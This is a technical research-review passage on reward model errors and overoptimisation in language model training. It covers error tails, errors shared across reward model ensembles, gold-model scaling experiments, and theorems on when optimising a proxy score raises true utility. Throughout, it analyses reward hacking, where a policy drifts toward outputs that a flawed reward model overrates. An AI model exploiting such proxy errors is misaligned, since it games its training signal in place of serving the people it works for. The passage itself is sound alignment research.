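A heavy upper tail in the difference is harder to interpret, because the first model may greatly overrate some outputs or the second may greatly underrate them. A third reward model with an independent error can distinguish these cases. If the difference between the second and third models has two light tails, neither has heavy-tailed errors in either direction, so the heavy tail must come from the first.

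Utility cancels out of the difference between the two models' scores only if both rise with it at the same rate. If the second model's scores rise half as much as the first's, half of the utility remains in the difference. The arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores can also differ between the models. To address this, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) added a training term that kept the sum of the two scores in each comparison close to zero. For existing models, an analyst can subtract each model's average score for the prompt.

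### Errors that reward models share

The independence of the two errors is the weak point. Suppose each error is the sum of a shared part C and a separate part, E₁ or E₂. Then

U₁ − U₂ = E₁ − E₂

and C has disappeared. If C has the power-law tail t⁻³ while E₁ and E₂ are normal, both reward models have heavy-tailed errors, but their difference is exactly normal.

Adding more reward models does not help identify errors that all the models share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this with a substitution. If we take any quantity h that varies between responses and averages zero, add it to the utility and subtract it from every model's error, all the scores stay the same, and so do the disagreements between models. No calculation on the scores alone can therefore distinguish utility that every model's score reflects from an error that every model shares.

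In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five versions of a small language model that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, their top-ranked responses differed more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run gave each other's top-ranked responses higher scores than models from different runs did, which suggests that they shared errors.

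Averaging five reward models improved the results, especially when the models came from different pretraining runs, but some errors remained. After training against the average, about half of a chat model's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. All the reward models gave higher scores to outputs with these changes, so subtracting one model's scores from another's would not have revealed the errors.

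The models in some ensembles share even more. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses the variance between ten reward models' scores as a measure of uncertainty. In the compact version, all ten models use the output of one shared network and differ only in their final layers, which have just 20,480 trainable parameters in total. Any error in the shared network's representation of the text can affect all ten scores.

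More recent evidence comes mostly from language models answering questions, not from reward models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models' errors are correlated, particularly among accurate models and models with the same developer or architecture. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. In that study, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Many reward models start from language models like these, so they may inherit shared misconceptions. However, neither study measured the tail of a score.

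Afrin and Shihab estimated that four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. Their formula for the effective number of J models with equal error variance is J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between errors. Their estimate implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. The true correlation may be lower, because they used another reward model as a stand-in for quality. They prove that independent noise in such a stand-in looks exactly like an error shared by all the models under test.

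Two stand-ins for utility can correct for this if their errors are independent. The correction multiplies the reward model's errors measured against one stand-in by its errors measured against the other, so that the stand-ins' noise averages out. This worked on artificial data. On real mathematics answers, though, 80 pairs of responses gave a bound on the error that was too loose to be useful, and a precise bound would take an estimated 100,000 pairs. Even then, the correction would recover only the variance and correlation of the errors, not the shape of their tails.

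### Gold reward models

Researchers can also treat one model's scores as the true utility. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton did this with a reward model called the gold model. They used it to label which of two responses was better, then trained smaller proxy models on those labels. Because the gold model can score any output, a proxy's error can be measured even for open-ended prompts, once both scores are in the same units. The three researchers measured the gap between proxy and gold scores as optimisation increased, and found that it was very similar for larger and smaller policies.

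*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still uses this design, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as gold and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Its scaling laws, like those from 2022, describe average rewards. The researchers could use the same data to make a log-survival plot of the proxy's errors, with as many observations as they wanted to generate.

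Such a plot would miss some of the error that matters, because it measures only where the proxy differs from the gold model. The gold model may itself have learned some of the biases of human annotators. If it overrates long answers and the proxy copies it exactly, the measured error is zero.

The choice of judge can make a similar difference. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and then with a language model that had not seen those data. The language model's judgments showed more cases in which further training made the responses worse.

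### Do the results carry over to tasks without checkable answers?

The audits of checkable tasks used the same kinds of reward models that developers use for advice, summaries and conversation. Extreme scores for wrong mathematics answers would be a reason to distrust a reward model elsewhere. Good behaviour on mathematics is much weaker evidence that a reward model can be trusted elsewhere, because results did not carry over reliably even between checkable tasks. Six of the 13 reward models in *Whether or Where?* had a negative tail excess on Python, and none did on the other four tasks. For those six, the sign of the excess on Python also changed with the language model that wrote the programs.

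Open-ended tasks may differ even more. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as stand-ins for quality. The models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school-level mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On open-ended prompts, an error measured against one model could therefore look quite different when measured against the other. Yano and colleagues limit their theory to verifiable problems and leave open-ended tasks to future work.

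Human ratings can partly replace a checker. An analyst could sample 16,000 responses to open-ended prompts and ask several people to rate only the 160 that the reward model scored highest. If the raters found most of these mediocre, the high scores would be largely due to error. If they found them excellent, the scores might reflect real quality, although raters and reward models can share biases, such as a preference for confident writing.

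Rating the highest-scoring outputs would not reveal disastrous outputs with ordinary scores. Such outputs can make the error heavy-tailed while the score stays light-tailed. A set of mathematics problems contains none of them, because no wrong answer is worse than any other. To find disasters, people would have to read responses from the whole range of scores. If one response in 10,000 were a disaster, they would need to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

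## Does a light-tailed error make it safe to optimise the score?

If the error is independent of true utility and its tail falls faster than every exponential, strong optimisation eventually raises utility. If error and utility depend on each other, utility can stop rising or fall below the base policy's average, even when score, utility and error are all normally distributed.

### Why independence helps

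The main positive result is Theorem 4 of Kwa and colleagues. It assumes that utility and error are independent and light-tailed, that utility has no upper limit, and that the score has a continuous distribution. Under these assumptions, the mean utility of the optimal policy grows without limit as the penalty rate β falls towards zero.

The simplest reason is that the error cancels. The weight that the optimal policy gives each response splits into two factors:

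exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β)

Under independence, the second factor has the same average at every level of utility, so it cancels when we normalise the probabilities. This leaves the base distribution of utility reweighted by exp(V/β), exactly as if the reward model made no errors. A smaller β shifts more of the weight to the highest utilities. The last step of the published proof assumes the result it sets out to show, that the mean utility becomes infinite, but this argument fills that gap.

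The error still lowers the utility the policy reaches at a given KL divergence, because some of that divergence goes into raising the error. If utility is standard normal and the error is normal with variance b, the optimal policy has a mean utility of 1/β and a KL divergence of (1 + b)/(2β²). At a divergence of 8 nats, mean utility is 4 with no error, 2.8 when b is 1, and 1.8 when b is 4.

The cancellation fails if the average of exp(X/β) is infinite. This happens for every β if the tail is heavy, and for small β if it is exponential. Suppose the error is exponential with mean 1 and utility is standard normal. As β falls to 1, mean error goes to infinity but mean utility rises only to 1. When β ≤ 1, the objective has no finite maximum and no optimal policy exists. Theorem 4 therefore requires tails that fall faster than every exponential, although the definition of "light-tailed" includes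 exponential ones. On Zhang and colleagues' scale, where tails fall roughly as exp(−t^θ), θ must be above 1.

Theorem 6 in the same paper states this requirement explicitly. In the theorem, optimisation means keeping only the base policy's responses that score above a threshold t. Utility and the error X must again be independent, and the ratio P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) must go to zero as t grows. A normal error meets the ratio condition, but an exponential one does not, because its ratio is the same at every t. Beyond independence, utility must only have a finite mean and be unbounded above. Under these conditions, the mean utility of the remaining responses goes to infinity as t rises.

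The result holds because an extra unit of utility lets a response pass the threshold with one unit less error. A standard normal error is about 110 times as likely to exceed 4 as to exceed 5, and about 15,000 times as likely to exceed 9 as to exceed 10, so a higher threshold favours high-utility responses more strongly.

### What happens when utility has a limit?

The inferences from the score's tail to the error's are simplest when utility is bounded, but both theorems require utility to have no upper limit. We can still infer a light-tailed error from a light-tailed score if utility has a lower limit, or if utility and error are independent, as the theorems already assume. If utility has a maximum, the cancellation argument still works, and mean utility approaches that maximum instead of infinity.

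*Whether or Where?* covers bounded utility for selection by score. It assumes an independent error and looks at how steeply the logarithm of the error's density falls at large values. If this slope tends to λ, the expected utility of a response with an extremely high score tends to

E[V exp(λV)] / E[exp(λV)]

Under a normal error, the slope grows without limit and expected utility tends to its maximum. Under a Laplace error, which has an exponential tail on each side, the slope is constant and expected utility levels off between the base policy's average and the maximum. Under a heavy-tailed error, such as a power law or a lognormal, the slope goes to zero and expected utility returns to the base policy's average.

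For example, suppose half of all responses are right and worth 1, and the rest are worth 0. The table gives the probability that a response is right, given its score. The normal and Laplace errors have scale 1, and the Student t error has 3 degrees of freedom.

| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% |
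| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

The Laplace error is light-tailed, but 27% of the highest-scoring responses are still wrong. If its scale were 2, 38% would be wrong. Even under a normal error, the proportion of wrong answers chosen by best-of-N falls more slowly than any negative power of N.

### A fall in the middle

These limits describe extreme scores, and expected utility can still fall as the score rises towards them. The same paper proves that this never happens if the error's density is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of the density never curves upwards. Normal and Laplace densities are log-concave. For any error density that is not log-concave, there is a utility distribution with only two possible values for which expected utility falls over some range of scores.

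The fall can be large when a light-tailed error has two clusters. Suppose again that half the responses are right and worth 1, and the others are worth 0. Among right and wrong responses alike, 99% have a normal error centred on 0 and 1% have one centred on 10, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. Best-of-7 chooses a right answer 96% of the time. With more draws, the sample often includes just one response from the second cluster, which gets the highest score even if it is wrong, and accuracy falls to 75% at around N = 140. By N = 1,000 the sample usually includes several such responses, the highest-scoring one is nearly always right, and accuracy is above 99%. The optimal policy under a KL penalty avoids this dip, because the error cancels whatever its shape.

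If error and utility are independent, any policy that reweights the base policy's responses by an increasing function of their scores also has a mean utility at least as high as the base policy's, even if the error is heavy-tailed. This is because a response with higher utility needs less error to reach a given score, so it is at least as likely to reach it. The result covers best-of-N, selection by a threshold and the optimal policy under a KL penalty. If such a policy has a lower mean utility than the base policy, error and utility cannot be independent.

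### Is independence plausible?

When the researchers first posted their argument on a forum, readers objected to the independence assumption. One critic didn't expect a proxy's failures to resemble independent random noise, because a proxy usually works in the ordinary situations that motivated it and may fail completely elsewhere. Smiles on human-looking faces normally indicate happy people, but they wouldn't in a world with far more lifelike models of people than actual people. Similarly, an expert who judges most research proposals well may be fooled by an extremely skilful manipulator.

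The researchers agreed that the assumption was strong and probably false in practice, but defended it as a toy model. Some features of a proposal raise its rating by making it better, while others, such as sophisticated words or an optimistic tone, raise the rating without improving the proposal, and the two kinds might be roughly unrelated. The later paper adds that the obvious ways to weaken the assumption make the theorems false.

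In the paper's example, utility is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when utility lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The reward model is therefore right on average at every level of utility, and the score, the utility and the error are all light-tailed. If the error were instead independent of utility, with variance 4, utility would go to infinity as the score rises. When the error depends on utility, as it does here, the paper gives the limit as 0.

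The limit appears to be 1 instead. At a high score s, almost every response comes from the band between −1 and 1, because a large error there is far more likely than a utility of s. Within the band, a response with utility v has a relative weight of

exp(−v²/2 − (s − v)²/8)

which is proportional to exp(sv/4 − 5v²/8). As s grows, this favours the top of the band more and more strongly. The table compares expected utility at several scores with the independent case.

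| Score | Error only inside the band | Independent error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 50 | 0.9 | 10 |

The correction doesn't affect the paper's point, since utility stays finite, whereas independence would make it infinite. At a score of 2, removing the errors outside the band helps, because the score is then more often accurate. At higher scores it hurts, because mediocre responses still get large overestimates and excellent ones no longer do. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy's mean utility also tends to 1 as β goes to zero. If the band ran from −3 to −2 instead, the limit would be −2, well below the base policy's average.

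### The most variable errors win

*Whether or Where?* proves a general version of this for bounded utility. Suppose the error is normal with mean zero, but its variance depends on utility and is largest at a single level of utility. As the score rises, expected utility tends to that level, whether it is good or bad.

To see why, consider the logarithm of the density of the error s − v that a response with utility v needs in order to score s. Apart from a small term, it is

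−(s − v)² / (2σ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the error at that utility. The largest part, −s²/(2σ²), depends on σ but not on v. Utility first matters in a term proportional to s, so at extreme scores a larger σ outweighs any advantage in utility.

The difference in variance must be large for this to matter in practice. Suppose good and bad responses are equally common. Good ones are worth 1 and have errors with standard deviation 1, while bad ones are worth −1 and have errors with standard deviation 1.2. At a score of 3, a response is about 42 times as likely to be good as bad. Bad responses become more likely only at scores above about 11, which no feasible sample would reach.

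The paper's simulations used a much larger difference, with errors about 7.4 times as spread out for the worst responses as for the best. Utility was uniformly distributed between −1.73 and 1.73. In four of the six settings, the utility of best-of-N rose and then fell within 512 draws. When the correlation between score and utility was 0.5, utility peaked at N = 4 and then dropped by 1.94. The peak can't have been above 1.73, so utility must have ended below zero, the average for a random response. At a correlation of 0.8, the reward model ranked 83% of pairs correctly, but utility still fell after N = 32. When the best responses had the most variable errors, utility was highest at N = 512 in all six settings.

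On checkable tasks, wrong answers usually had more variable scores than right ones, which is the harmful direction. An error proportional to utility could also be harmful. If the worst responses have utilities further from zero than the best ones, their errors have the largest variance, and best-of-N eventually chooses them.

### When dependence is harmless or even helpful

Dependence doesn't always stop utility from rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study the case in which utility and error are jointly normal. Let a be the variance of utility, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. With both means zero, expected utility among responses scoring above a high threshold m is roughly

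m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

The paper assumes that utility varies more than the error, which guarantees that a + c is positive, so utility keeps rising with the threshold. Without this assumption, c can be below −a, which makes the coefficient negative. For example, with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra unit of score lowers expected utility by a quarter of a unit, even though every distribution is normal.

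Ordinary testing would reveal this failure, because a + c is the covariance between score and utility, so the reward model would score worse responses higher throughout its range. Unequal error variances are harder to notice, since ranking accuracy in the simulation was still 83%. The paper's abstract concludes that when both tails are light, dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect. That holds for its jointly normal case, but the band example shows it isn't true of light tails in general.

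Majka and El-Mhamdi also find that, among responses scoring above a threshold, the correlation between score and utility shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. This happens even while expected utility is growing, so a weak correlation among the top scores doesn't show that selection has started to do harm.

An ideal reward model would have an error that depends on utility. If its score is the expected utility of a response given everything it has learned, its errors average zero at every score. Raising the score by one unit then raises expected utility by one unit, however heavy the tails of the error are. The covariance between error and utility is Var(U) − Var(V), where U is the score and V is the utility. This is negative unless the score always equals the utility, because the model underrates exceptionally good responses that it cannot fully distinguish from ordinary ones.

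A reward model's errors can average zero at each level of utility or at each score, and only the second makes its score safe to optimise. In the band example, the errors meet the first condition, but a response that scores 50 has an expected error of about 49. To meet the second, the errors must average zero even at scores so high that the training data contained almost no examples of them.

### Why did utility fall if the tails are light?

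In the 2022 experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the gold model's score rose and then fell as optimisation against a smaller proxy increased. For best-of-N, the gold score closely followed the curve

d · (A − Bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

with constants A and B that varied with the size of the proxy. The researchers chose this formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

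Independent normal errors cannot explain the fall. As the paper notes, if utility is normal and the proxy adds independent normal noise, expected utility always rises with the proxy's score. The researchers suspected that optimisation had moved the responses outside the range of the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy might keep rewarding extra length after it had stopped helping. Its error would then grow with length once utility had stopped improving.

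Kwa and colleagues faced the same puzzle, because their probes of open reward models mostly suggested light tails. They too think dependence explains it. Responses with large errors may have features that the reward model scores highly but people don't like. They suggest it may be possible to build reward models whose errors are unrelated to what people care about, so that a high-scoring response need not be a worse one.

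In a footnote they give two other possibilities: their search may have missed heavy tails, or OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors while the open ones do not.

One way to test these explanations is to check whether utility falls below the base policy's average. An independent heavy-tailed error can bring utility back down to that average but not below it. The fitted curve for best-of-N returns to its starting value at four times the divergence at which it peaks, then falls below it. If the gold score follows the curve that far, independent errors can't be the whole explanation, however heavy their tail. But an extrapolated curve is weaker evidence than a measured result below the average.

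One such measurement comes from a different task, in which the Python programs Starling-7B chose were correct less often than randomly chosen ones. Independent errors could not have caused this, so error and correctness must be dependent for this reward model and task. The errors could also be heavy-tailed, and the result doesn't show what happened in OpenAI's experiments.

A shortage of training data could also limit utility without any heavy tail. In the theoretical model of *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, true rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, and comparisons provide information only about the responses they include. With M comparisons, no policy can raise the mean true reward by more than

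σ · √(2 log(1 + 2pM))

where p is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit only from about 3.8σ to 5.2σ. In experiments with that range of data, the peak gold score grew roughly as the square root of log M, as the model predicts. This explains why the peak is limited, but not why utility falls after it, since a policy that used the comparisons optimally would level off instead.

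Experiments with a gold model could help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could put the proxy's and gold model's scores in the same units, group the base policy's responses by gold score, and compare the distribution of errors across groups. If the errors were independent of gold utility, the distribution would be the same in every group. If the low-scoring groups had the most variable errors but all the tails looked light, the errors' dependence on gold utility would be the more likely cause of the fall.
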